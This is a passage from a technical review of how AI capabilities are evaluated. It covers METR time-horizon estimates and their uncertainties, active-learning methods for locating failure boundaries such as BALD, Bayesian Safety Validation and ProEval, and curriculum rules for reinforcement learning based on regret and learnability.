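Even at 50%, the estimates are rough. Kwa gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and says the true value could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. For Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes this to a nearly saturated benchmark, with few tasks left that the best models fail. If an agent passes most of the longest tasks, the length at which it would succeed half the time is at or beyond the limit of the data, so the fit has to extrapolate.

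Saturation also prevents METR from setting an upper limit on a model's capabilities, which a developer needs to argue that the model lacks a dangerous capability. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before release on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it could not set that limit with those tasks alone.

### METR's own cautions

METR publishes an 80% horizon alongside the 50% horizon, but Kwa warns that the two are not fully independent estimates. The curve has only two parameters, so its top and bottom cannot move separately. If an agent gets better at the long tasks it usually fails, the fitted slope becomes shallower, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the agent has not got worse at any task.

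A few surprising failures on tasks of a few minutes can also add hours to a model's 50% horizon. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), Alexander Barry, also writing for METR, changed Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered agent was strictly better than the real one, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. A steep logistic curve makes failure on very short tasks almost impossible, so when a real agent fails a few of them, the whole fitted curve flattens. This lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon.

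Barry tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve, including some that allow a small failure rate even on the easiest tasks, and looked at errors in the task lengths. Individual human timings were usually within a factor of three of the true length, and expert estimates within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated length most for the longest tasks in the set, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

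| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent 50% horizons | Effect on recent 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Other reasonable curves | down by up to 35% | up by up to 100% |
| Correcting for noisy task lengths | down about 30% (range 0–60%) | up about 20% (range 0–50%) |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | down 10–15% | smaller effect |
| Leaving out public tasks | down 40% for Opus 4.6, mostly within 10% for others | down for most recent models |

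Most of these changes stay within the published confidence intervals, which reflects the width of the intervals as much as the soundness of the fit. The 40% drop for Opus 4.6 came almost entirely from five research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Barry treats the drop as an example of how much a few tasks can matter, and considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any choice of curve.

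METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Kwa estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, more than the whole current set contains. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time would fail only about three of the 300. The share of tasks that are broken or wrongly scored (label noise) would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero, but the estimated 50% horizons would hardly change.

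### Human time as a measure of difficulty

The logistic fit also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data for 26 AI models. Their first statistical model replaces the straight line with a spline, a curve that can bend but never falls, and uses the same spline for every AI. Their second is an item response model that estimates a separate difficulty for each task from its human time, its family and the results of all the AIs that attempted it.

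Both fits are nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so in METR's set, a task that takes a person 30 minutes is barely harder for an AI than one that takes 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore required much less progress than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. Where the fit is flat, a small gain in ability or a small error moves the half-success point a long way.

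When Nguyen and Fithian fitted the curves on some task families and predicted results on the rest, both of their models beat the ordinary logistic fit on all twelve measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. The curves are nearly the same for the strongest models, so the re-analysis changes the estimates for older models more than those for current ones. It does not change the exponential trend. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than those in the set should follow the same line, and there could be another flat or steep stretch at those lengths.

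They also found that repeated runs of the same AI on the same task gave the same result far more often than the logistic fit implies. If runs were independent draws from the fitted curve, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Six runs of a task with a 50% chance of success would all give the same result only 3% of the time, so such tasks must be uncommon. At the 50% horizon, an agent mostly passes about half of the tasks consistently and fails the rest consistently. Extra runs on the same tasks therefore add little precision, and METR needs more tasks instead.

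### The November 2026 update

By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new estimates in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of task that the best models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with a long-run rate of every six to seven months in Kwa's January account.

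Progress was weaker on tasks that depend on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are hard to fit into the time-horizon method because it requires a clear pass or fail, and a program can't easily check whether a research idea is good.

### Which success rate to report

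The case for 50% is strongest for tracking progress. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor, such as timing people who are uniformly too slow, leaves the doubling time unchanged. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves changed much more; accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic timing error as large as the differences between people changed them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time itself could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

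If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, an estimate of twice the true value puts a model only 3.6 months ahead of its true place on the trend. METR adds that its 50% and 80% trends are very similar, and it expects trends at higher reliability levels to be similar too. The formula supports this only if β stays constant, which makes the horizon at each reliability level a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon. Barry got the best predictions on unseen task families by giving all models the same slope. That favours a shared slope for METR's tasks, but it can't confirm the 99% trend, because a shared slope makes the trends identical by assumption.

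For someone deciding whether to delegate work to a model, the success rate on short, routine tasks is more useful than the 50% horizon, and testers have to measure that rate directly. Kwa says that a 50% horizon of X hours doesn't mean people can delegate tasks shorter than X hours, and that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, especially if a mistake is damaging and hard to spot.

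*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR horizons from a general index of AI capability rather than measuring them directly. The choice of threshold can't explain so large a gap, since moving from 50% to 80% shortens a horizon by a factor of 4 when β = 1 and 10 when β = 0.6. The kind of work is a more likely cause. Kwa reports that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and real office work is messier than METR's self-contained tasks.

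A fixed threshold may also be unfair to AI, because people don't succeed every time either. A logistic curve fitted to the human attempts in METR's data drops to 50% at about 98 minutes, which is shorter than GPT-5's horizon. An alternative is to report the longest task on which an agent is at least as reliable as people, which is where the agent's curve crosses the human one. For GPT-5 this is about 4.5 hours, twice its 50% horizon. This seems a more natural measure of whether an agent can replace a person, and it would allow for tasks that nobody completes reliably.

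The crossing point is very unstable when the two slopes are close. Claude Opus 4.5's slope was almost the same as the human curve's, and the two curves crossed at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. On the human curve, people have a 22% chance of completing a 16-hour task. If better-motivated people would complete such tasks half the time, the crossing point falls to 36 minutes. It isn't clear from METR's human data which success rate is closer to the truth, since Kwa says that people often failed for reasons unrelated to METR's question.

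## Active learning and the search for the failure boundary

A time horizon describes each task only by its length, so the half-success point is a single length. Most inputs vary in more than one way. A landing system may miss the runway because of the angle of approach, the distance or a combination of the two, so the points where it starts to fail form a line. This line, the failure boundary, separates the inputs the system mostly handles from those it mostly fails. Active learning, in which an algorithm chooses its own data, offers several ways to find the boundary with few runs.

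### Uncertainty sampling

Active learning was first of all a way to save on human labelling. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, trained programs to recognise news stories on ten subjects, such as savings bonds or Burma, from their titles. Fewer than 1 title in 200 belonged to any one subject, so a person who labelled 500 random titles might find no examples at all. Their method, uncertainty sampling, repeats four steps:

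1. Train a classifier on the titles labelled so far.
2. Use it to estimate the chance that each unlabelled title belongs to the subject.
3. Have a person label the titles with estimates closest to 0.5.
4. Add the new labels and return to step 1.

They began with three examples of the subject and added four titles per round, up to 999. For comparison, they also tried relevance sampling, which labels the titles estimated most likely to belong to the subject. If we replace "belongs to the subject" with "makes the model fail", relevance sampling searches for the worst cases, while uncertainty sampling searches for the failure boundary.

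Uncertainty sampling produced a better classifier than relevance sampling on all ten subjects. On Burma, it scored 0.65, compared with 0.20 for relevance sampling, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Random sampling sometimes needed 500 times as many labels to do as well. That figure somewhat overstates the advantage of uncertainty sampling, because the training program seems to have made poor use of large samples. On six subjects, 999 chosen titles produced a better classifier than the full set of 319,463. Lewis and Gale suspect that the program kept too many words as features.

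Relevance sampling tends to pick near-duplicates, since the titles with the highest estimated relevance resemble those already labelled. Lewis and Gale still consider it reasonable for a user who wants relevant texts more than a good classifier.

### The interval that bisection misses

The savings are easiest to see with one-dimensional inputs. Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the system passes on every input below an unknown cut-off and fails on every input above it. At first the tester knows only that the cut-off lies between 0 and 1, so the predicted chance of failure at 0.5 is one half, and uncertainty sampling picks that input. If the system passes, the cut-off lies between 0.5 and 1, and the next input is 0.75. Each run of this process, called bisection, halves the interval that contains the cut-off, so ten runs narrow it to a width of 1/1,024.

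Random inputs locate the cut-off much more slowly than bisection. With n random inputs, the nearest pass and the nearest fail are each about 1/n of the range from the cut-off on average, so reducing the gap between them to a thousandth of the range takes about 2,000 runs. The general rule, which Dasgupta gives in *Two faces of active learning*, is that random sampling needs on the order of 1/ε labels to reach an error of ε, while bisection needs on the order of log(1/ε), so about 20 labels chosen by bisection can replace a million random ones.

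Suppose the system fails above 0.7 and also between 0.20 and 0.25. Bisection tries 0.5 (pass), 0.75 (fail), 0.625 (pass), 0.6875 (pass), 0.71875 (fail) and so on towards 0.7. It never tries anything below 0.5, so the tester concludes that the system fails on 30% of inputs when the true figure is 35%. Further bisection will not correct this. Sixty random inputs would have a 95% chance of hitting the second interval at least once.

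Dasgupta calls this problem sampling bias. As a learner picks the points that seem most informative, its data look less and less like the population they came from. In one example, four groups of points on a line hold 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the data. In testing terms, the first group passes, the second fails, the third passes on its left side and fails on its right, and the fourth fails. A small random sample will probably come from the two large groups, which puts the first estimate of the cut-off near the middle, in the third group. Every later query then falls in that group. The learner settles on a cut-off there and misclassifies the whole second group, an error of 5%. A cut-off just before the second group would have an error of only 2.5%, but the learner never finds it, even with unlimited labels.

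Dasgupta describes a remedy in which the learner keeps every cut-off consistent with the results so far, instead of only the best one, and tests any point on which those cut-offs disagree. After a few results from the two large groups, the remaining cut-offs are spread over the whole space between those groups, so the learner still tests points in the second group.

This works for Dasgupta's example but not for the interval between 0.20 and 0.25. If every candidate explanation is a single cut-off, a pass at 0.5 implies that everything below 0.5 passes. A version that tolerates some errors would still only find the best single cut-off, which is 0.7. The tester has to allow for isolated failing intervals, and then a pass at 0.5 is no evidence about whether 0.22 passes. It takes 20 evenly spaced runs to guarantee hitting an interval of width 0.05. Six runs of bisection at each of the three edges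 then locate every edge to within 0.001, for a total of 38 runs.

Finding a failing region therefore takes more runs than locating its edges, and the difference grows quickly with the number of dimensions. To be sure of hitting a region 0.05 wide in every direction, the tester needs 400 runs if the inputs have two dimensions and 3.2 million if they have five.

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, correct the bias with weights. Every input keeps some chance of selection, and each result is weighted in inverse proportion to that chance. If the learner tests inputs in an apparently safe region with a probability of 1%, a failure there gets a weight of 100. The estimates are then right on average, but a single result can change them a lot, so the method also has to control their variance.

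### Ignorance and randomness

Bisection assumes that an input always gives the same result, but a language model can succeed on one run and fail on the next. A predicted failure probability of one half can therefore mean either that the tester doesn't know how the model behaves on the input or that the model fails on it half the time. Running the input again reduces the tester's uncertainty but not the model's randomness.

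Uncertainty sampling treats the two cases alike. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, separate them with a score called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement):

BALD(x) = H[y | x, D] − E[H[y | x, θ]]

Here y is the result of running input x, D is the data so far, θ is one possible setting of the predictor's parameters, and E is the average over the settings that remain plausible. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a pass-or-fail result with failure chance q, entropy is −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q), which is 1 bit at q = 0.5 and 0 when the result is certain. The first term is the total uncertainty about the result. The second is the uncertainty due to randomness, which would remain even if the tester knew θ.

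All three inputs below have a predicted failure chance of one half.

| What the tester believes about the failure chance | Total uncertainty | Randomness | BALD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| 0.2 or 0.8, equally likely | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Exactly 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

One run of the first input is enough to determine its failure chance, while a thousand runs of the third would leave its next result as unpredictable as before. Houlsby and colleagues cite demonstrations in which a method that uses only the first term keeps querying noisy regions and points near the boundary. They say this happens because the method doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of uncertainty.

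BALD can also direct testing away from a stretch of boundary that is already well known. Houlsby and colleagues apply it to a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result at an untested input from the results at similar inputs. The prediction's standard error, σ, is larger for inputs far from any tested ones. For an input predicted to fail half the time, their formula for the BALD score reduces to 1 − C/√(σ² + C²), where C is about 1.04. The score is 0.67 bits when σ = 3, 0.28 when σ = 1 and zero when σ = 0.

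Randomness also limits how many labels active learning can save. If even the best available classifier has an error rate of ν, Dasgupta shows that in the worst case the number of labels needed for high precision (small ε) grows as ν²/ε², compared with ν/ε² for random sampling. With ν = 5%, the saving is at most about twentyfold, whatever the precision. Randomness also makes bisection unreliable near the boundary, where a single unlucky result sends the search into the wrong half and the basic method never rechecks the half it discarded.

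Whether randomness is a nuisance depends on the purpose of the test. Once a tester knows that a model refuses a dangerous request exactly half the time, that request gets a BALD score of zero, yet the refusal rate may be the most important finding in a safety test. However, a model rewarded for writing inputs with uncertain results can write questions whose answers are random.

*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) raises another objection to BALD, that its score ignores which inputs people want predictions for. A tester who uses BALD may learn a lot about how a system behaves on inputs it will almost never receive.

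### Classifying every input

A tester can find where a system fails without measuring its exact failure rate on every input. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (Gotovos, Casati and colleagues, 2013) studies the task of classifying every input as above or below a chosen threshold. Once the plausible range of failure rates for an input lies entirely on one side of the threshold, the tester can stop running that input and use the remaining runs on unclassified ones.

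*Truncated Variance Reduction*, by Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues, uses one algorithm both to find which inputs fall above or below a threshold, here a 50% success rate, and to find the input that maximizes a function, which here would be the worst input. In both cases the algorithm reduces uncertainty over the inputs still under consideration, and only the rule for dropping an input differs.

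| Plausible failure rate | Search for the worst input | Level-set estimation |
|---|---|---|
| 80–95% | keep testing | done: fails |
| 75–90% | keep testing | done: fails |
| 35–60% | drop | keep testing |
| 1–10% | drop | done: passes |

When two inputs are known to be on the bad side of the threshold and a third could be on either side, a search for the worst input uses the remaining runs to decide which of the two bad inputs is worse. Level-set estimation uses them to find out which side the third input is on.

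The threshold doesn't have to be 50%. A developer who can accept a 1% failure rate wants to find the boundary where the success probability is 0.99. Finding it takes many runs, because even after 400 runs of an input that fails 1% of the time, the standard error of the estimated failure rate is half a percentage point.

### Bayesian Safety Validation

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) combines a search for the failure boundary with two other rules for choosing test inputs, then uses the resulting map to estimate how often a system will fail in service. The method treats the system as a black box that takes an input and returns a pass or a fail. A Gaussian process serves as a surrogate, a fast approximation of the system that gives each input x a predicted failure chance f(x) and an uncertainty s(x).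 The tester must also supply u(x), the likelihood that input x will occur in service.

Each round adds one run under each rule and then refits the surrogate.

- **Explore uncertainty.** Run the input with the highest s(x) · u(x)^(1/αt), where t is the round and α is a constant.
- **Refine the boundary.** Run the input with the highest [f(1 − f) + 0.1s] · u(x)^(1/αt).
- **Sample the failing regions.** Among inputs where f + 0.1s is at least 0.5, draw one at random, favouring inputs that are likely in service and that the surrogate gives a high chance of failure.

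The exponent 1/αt makes the search start with common inputs and move on to rare ones. With α = 1, an input 100 times less likely than another has its score multiplied by 0.01 in round 1, 0.63 in round 10 and 0.95 in round 100.

The boundary rule applies the formula for the learnability score, p(1 − p), to the surrogate's prediction. If the system always gives the same result for the same input, a prediction of one half can only come from the surrogate's lack of information, so the rule cannot favor inputs because their results are random.

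Moss and colleagues estimate the failure probability of such a system from the finished map, without further runs of the real system. They divide the two-dimensional input space into a 500 × 500 grid and mark each point as failing if f is at least 0.5. They then divide the total likelihood u(x) of the failing points by the total for all points. An error in the boundary therefore affects the estimate only in proportion to the likelihood of the points it misclassifies.

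For a system with random results, they weight the actual runs instead. Each run's weight is its input's likelihood in real use divided by the likelihood that the tester selects it. Suppose 1% of real inputs come from a dangerous region, but the tester takes 500 of 1,000 runs from it and sees 300 failures there and none elsewhere. Runs from the region have a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and the others 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, so the estimated failure rate is (300 × 0.02)/1,000 = 0.6%, compared with 30% without weighting. A tester can therefore concentrate on likely failures and still estimate the failure rate in real use, provided that u(x) is accurate.

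Moss and colleagues first tried the method on three artificial problems with known failure probabilities, using 999 runs on each. They compared it with four standard ways of spreading runs over the input space, and fitted the same surrogate to the runs from each method.

| Problem | Error of the four standard designs | Error with the three rules |
|---|---|---|
| One failing region, rarely met in service | 26–58% | 0.7% |
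| Two separate squares | 17–27% | 0.7% |
| Three separate regions | 0.3–10% | 0.1% |

These are errors relative to the true failure probability. Drawing inputs from the service distribution did much worse on the first problem, where 252,500 runs were too few to produce an estimate.

They then tested the rules separately and in combination on the two squares, with 90 runs each time.

| Rules used | Share of runs that failed | Error in failure probability |
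|---|---|---|
| Explore | 4% | 4.4% |
| Boundary | 41% | 94% |
| Sample failures | 71% | 22% |
| Explore and boundary | 19% | 18% |
| Boundary and sample failures | 44% | 25% |
| Explore and sample failures | 32% | 10% |
| All three | 30% | 3.6% |

Used on its own, the boundary rule gave by far the worst estimate, although 41% of its runs were failures. Moss and colleagues explain that without exploration, the rule can concentrate its runs on a single failing region, which is a two-dimensional version of the bisection problem.

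Exploration alone came close to the full method. The gap between 4.4% and 3.6% may well be chance, since each figure averages only five repetitions. Adding just one of the other two rules to exploration made the estimate worse, which is another reason to doubt the full method's advantage. The other two rules more clearly help find failures. The full method found about seven times as many failures as exploration alone, and its most likely failure was about eight times as likely to occur in service.

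The main application was a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. The inputs were the angle of approach and the distance to the runway, and a flight simulator turned each pair into an image. The network failed in 571 of 999 runs, but weighting the runs by their likelihood in service gave an estimated failure rate of 0.58%. Sampling directly from the service distribution would have found about six failures in the same number of runs. The developers were using the results to supplement certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft by the US aviation regulator.

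This experiment shows that the method finds failures, but not that the 0.58% figure is accurate, because nobody knows the runway detector's true failure rate. Moss and colleagues stress that the figure depends heavily on the assumed likelihoods. They chose these by hand and recommend learning them from flight data. The method also gets much harder to use with more inputs, because a grid of 500 points per dimension has 125 million points in three dimensions, and a prompt to a language model has no short list of numerical settings.

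### ProEval

Huang, Zeng and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted these ideas to language models in *ProEval* (2026). They also use a Gaussian process as a surrogate, but fit it in advance to other models' results. If earlier models tended to fail the same two questions, a failure on one raises the new model's predicted chance of failing the other. For questions without past results, the surrogate uses text embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.

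To find failures, the method considers only questions for which μ + βσ is at least λ. Here μ is the predicted failure score, σ is its uncertainty, λ is the failure threshold and β sets how cautious the search is. Among these, it picks the question with the largest σ, so a question with a predicted score of 0.55 and an uncertainty of 0.3 comes before one with a score of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.05. The method prefers the least-known inputs within the region where the model probably fails, rather than searching only for the boundary or only for the worst failures.

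A second version gives the selected questions to a generator, a language model that writes new, harder ones in the same style. A third also assigns the generator a topic so it doesn't keep writing variations on one problem. Huang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in this way, with Gemini 3 Pro as the generator, on yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning (StrategyQA) and on school mathematics (GSM8K). The table gives the share of 100 questions that the model failed, averaged over ten runs. Ranges cover two versions of the embeddings.

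| Source of the questions | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, random | 17% | 7% |
| Benchmark, surrogate's choice | 46–48% | 28–30% |
| Generator, no guidance | 30% | 7% |
| Generator, random topic | 20% | 5% |
| Generator, random examples | 22% | 6% |
| Generator, surrogate's examples | 33–40% | 21–28% |
| Generator, surrogate's examples and assigned topic | 26–33% | 21–31% |

The surrogate helped most with existing questions, where it roughly tripled or quadrupled the failure rate. Its examples also did clearly better than random ones when given to the generator, which is the best test of its value there. Part of the gap on GSM8K may come from prompt wording, because only the prompt with the surrogate's examples included an instruction to mimic their reasoning pattern.

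On StrategyQA, Gemini 3 Pro did about as well without guidance as with the topic method. This seems to be specific to that generator. With five others, unguided questions caused failures 7–15% of the time, while questions from all the guided versions caused failures 24–43% of the time.

A harder problem is that the generator also writes the answer key, so a mistake in the key can count as a failure by the tested model. Huang and colleagues checked 80 random questions by hand and found that the generator had answered 90% correctly. In most of the other cases the tested model was wrong too, and they conclude that the reported failure rates are, if anything, too low.

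Their own examples give reason for doubt. They print five mathematics questions that the guided method wrote and the model failed, and at least two have no valid answer. In one, a player answers 15 questions, with three times as many right as wrong, which would mean 11.25 right answers. In another, the same person would have to be both 25.5 and about 13.3 years old. The hand check sampled from all the generated questions, not just those the model failed, so it could easily understate the share of faulty questions among the failures.

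Huang and colleagues present the method as a way to map the whole failing region instead of finding a single failure. But they measured how many failures it found, how quickly it found them and how varied they were, not how much of the region it missed. Moss and colleagues could check their maps against the truth on the artificial problems. Huang and colleagues could have done a similar check, at least for existing questions, because they had full results for both benchmarks.

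ProEval also estimates a model's average score, by choosing the questions that most reduce uncertainty about that average. In the main experiment, it ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1% of the questions in each of nine benchmarks, which was 7 to 20 questions per benchmark. Random sampling alone had an average error of 6.7 percentage points. Adding the surrogate fitted to other models' results reduced the error to 2.7 points, and also choosing the questions reduced it to 1.5. More than three quarters of the improvement therefore came from the other models' results rather than the choice of questions.

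This dependence on other models is a weakness when the new model is unlike them. For Gemma 3 12B, a smaller model, the estimated error rate on GSM8K was off by 29.8 points, compared with 6.3 for random sampling. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend giving no estimate when fewer than three earlier models behave like the new one. In a separate set of 78 experiments, this rule withheld 17 estimates, and the average error fell from 3.9 points to 2.7 with those left out. But the rule measures similarity by results on other benchmarks, so it can't detect when a model resembles earlier models on those but fails in a new way on the benchmark being estimated.

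## Training on tasks the model sometimes solves

Researchers usually compare boundary-seeking tests and worst-case search indirectly, because each does best by its own measure. To compare them by the same measure, researchers can train copies of the same agent on tasks chosen by each method, then test every copy on the cases it handles worst. This shows which tasks an agent learns most from, which isn't quite the same as which tasks a tester learns most from.

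The agents in these experiments learn through reinforcement, in which they try tasks and become more likely to repeat actions that earned a reward. Researchers call each task a level (one maze, for example) and the sequence of levels a curriculum.

### Four ways to choose a level

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal of a maze and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is its success probability p. The simplest curriculum picks mazes at random. A minimax curriculum scores each maze by 1−p, so it picks those where the agent's average reward is lowest. A regret curriculum scores each maze by the best achievable reward minus the agent's own. The best achievable reward is 1 if there is a path to the goal and 0 otherwise. A learnability curriculum scores each maze by p(1−p).

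| Maze | Minimax | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Possible, but the agent never solves it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent solves it 1 time in 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Agent solves it half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Agent always solves it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For pass-or-fail levels, regret is the worst-case score with impossible levels excluded. Learnability excludes both impossible levels and possible levels that the agent has never solved.

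In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) compared the first three rules. Since nobody knows the best achievable reward in advance, they estimated it by training a second agent alongside the main one. A third network built the mazes, and its reward was the second agent's best result minus the main agent's average. An impossible maze gives the builder no reward because both agents fail. If agents get more reward for faster solutions, the builder gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the second agent solves and the main agent doesn't, so the mazes get harder gradually.

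With a minimax reward, the same builder learned to make the goal unreachable. On a difficult hand-designed maze called Labyrinth, agents from the regret curriculum succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for minimax and 0% for random mazes. On another maze, the success rates were 18%, 0% and 0%. Each figure comes from only five training runs, with ten trials per run. The problem with minimax was clearer in an experiment with a simulated hopping robot, where the adversary could push on the robot's joints. Once Dennis and colleagues removed the limit on the adversary's strength, the minimax version kept the robot's reward at zero for the rest of training.

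### Regret that the agent can't reduce

High regret means that a better result is possible, but not necessarily that this agent can learn to achieve it. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) uses as its main example a T-shaped maze with the goal at one end of the crossbar and no clue to which end. The agent gets +1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one. Guessing averages 0, so the regret stays at 1. In ordinary mazes, the agent could still learn a lot, but the best reward is 0.9, so regret is never above 0.9. A curriculum that always picks the highest regret therefore keeps returning to the T-mazes. In their experiment, the agent trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on ordinary ones.

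A game of 64 levers, only one of which is correct, makes the effect more extreme. In some levels the agent can see which lever is correct, and it gets +1 for choosing that lever and −1 for any other. In the other levels the answer is hidden and the stakes are ten times as high. Guessing when the answer is hidden loses about 9.7 on average, and the best possible result is 10, so the regret is about 19.7. When the answer is visible, the regret can't exceed 2. The regret-trained agent found the correct lever about 1 time in 64 when it was hidden, which is the best possible rate, but it also failed when the answer was visible.

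Their remedy runs the curriculum in stages. The agent first trains on the highest-regret levels until it stops improving. The method then freezes the agent's behaviour in the situations those levels produce and starts again with levels that the agent can tell apart from the earlier ones. With this change, the agent pulled the right lever every time it could see the answer.

Beukman and colleagues designed these experiments to produce the problem, and they acknowledge that it has rarely mattered on earlier benchmarks. They say this is partly because commonly used regret estimates are too inaccurate for training to settle on such levels.

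Learnability gives the lever trap a score of only 0.015, since p = 1/64, but it still overrates the T-maze. An agent that guesses at random there has p = 0.5, so the maze keeps getting the highest possible score. BALD was designed to solve the same problem in active learning, where a known coin flip looks as informative as an outcome the model is uncertain about because it lacks knowledge.

### Results on the agents' worst levels

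*No Regrets* measured how inaccurate two common estimates of regret are, using 2,500 levels for a simulated wheeled robot, spread evenly across success rates. The first estimate takes the highest reward the agent has ever obtained on a level and subtracts the future reward that the agent's value network predicts. The second averages the amounts by which outcomes exceeded the network's predictions. The first had no correlation with learnability and rose slightly with the success rate. The second correlated weakly with learnability, but was so noisy that it also ranked many solved levels highly.

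As a result, the curricula consisted mostly of easy levels. Over the course of training, agents succeeded on an average of 84% to 97% of attempts at the levels these methods had stored, and average learnability was 0.01 or 0.02 out of a possible 0.25. The team suspects that the cause is the value network, which has to predict rewards from a partial view of the surroundings.

Their alternative, Sampling For Learnability, is much simpler. The agent tries thousands of random levels, then trains for a while on those with the highest p(1−p) before the next search. On the chosen levels, the agent succeeded 59% of the time, and average learnability was 0.22. The random levels it searched through had an average success rate of 69% but an average learnability of only 0.01. On nearly all of them, the agent either almost always succeeded or almost always failed, which is also a good argument against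 training on random levels.

The team sampled 10,000 random solvable levels and gave each trained agent ten attempts at every level. They then reran each agent on the α% of levels where it had done worst, so that bad luck in the first run wouldn't make it look worse than it was. At α = 100, the measure is just average success, and on the robot task all the methods scored about the same. At smaller values of α, the learnability curriculum did better over a wide range. It also did best on the worst levels of two other environments: Minigrid, a set of simple mazes, and XLand-Minigrid, where the rules and goals change from level to level. On Minigrid, most of the methods had scored about the same in an ordinary test on hand-designed mazes. With half as many walls, which made the Minigrid levels easier, all the methods performed similarly, and some regret-based ones were slightly ahead on the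 very worst levels.

So training near p = 0.5 improved performance on levels far from p = 0.5. Worst-case selection also worked when it was limited to solvable levels. The team trained robots with a rule that scored these levels by 1−p, which is true regret by the table above. This rule did about as well as learnability, both on the worst levels and on a hand-designed test. It did poorly when applied to all levels, because it filled the curriculum with impossible ones.

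The worst-case rule therefore needs a way to reject invalid cases, which is much harder to provide for some tasks than for others. A short program can check whether a maze has a path to its goal, but not whether a mathematics question has a wrong answer key or an agent's task depends on a file that someone forgot to supply. Learnability needs no separate check, since a single success proves that a task is possible (as long as the scoring is right). However, it also rejects every task the agent hasn't solved yet, including the possible ones.

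To see how much of the benefit comes from this check, the team tried a rule that treats all levels with p strictly between 0 and 1 as equally good. It did worse than p(1−p) but still beat the regret-estimating methods on both the robot task and XLand-Minigrid. A score that is zero at p = 0 and otherwise favours low success rates, much like 1−p, matched p(1−p) on the robot task but struggled on XLand-Minigrid. The team also tried moving the score's peak, and on the robot task a peak at p = 0.6 worked best and one at 0.99 worked badly. These comparisons used three training runs each, so they are weak evidence for choosing 0.6 over 0.5.

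In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) gradually adjust how often each level appears in training, using whichever score the researcher supplies. On the worst α% of Minigrid levels, the version using true regret clearly beat every other method they tested. On XLand-Minigrid, their method improved on earlier work only when they supplied learnability. The two results are compatible because Minigrid was the only one of their environments where they could calculate true regret, so on XLand-Minigrid they were comparing learnability with an estimate of regret. The worst-case objective seems at least as good for making an agent robust if a tester can identify the valid cases and measure how far the agent falls short on them, but few testers can do either outside a maze.

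*No Regrets* covers only deterministic environments with pass-or-fail outcomes. When rewards can take many values, the natural substitute for p(1−p) is the variance of the rewards. But Monette and colleagues found that in several environments this variance was high on levels where agents did very badly, so they gave less weight to levels whose average reward was far from the overall average. With that change, the score beat the best earlier method on Craftax, a complex survival game.

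### Why a group of rollouts needs mixed results

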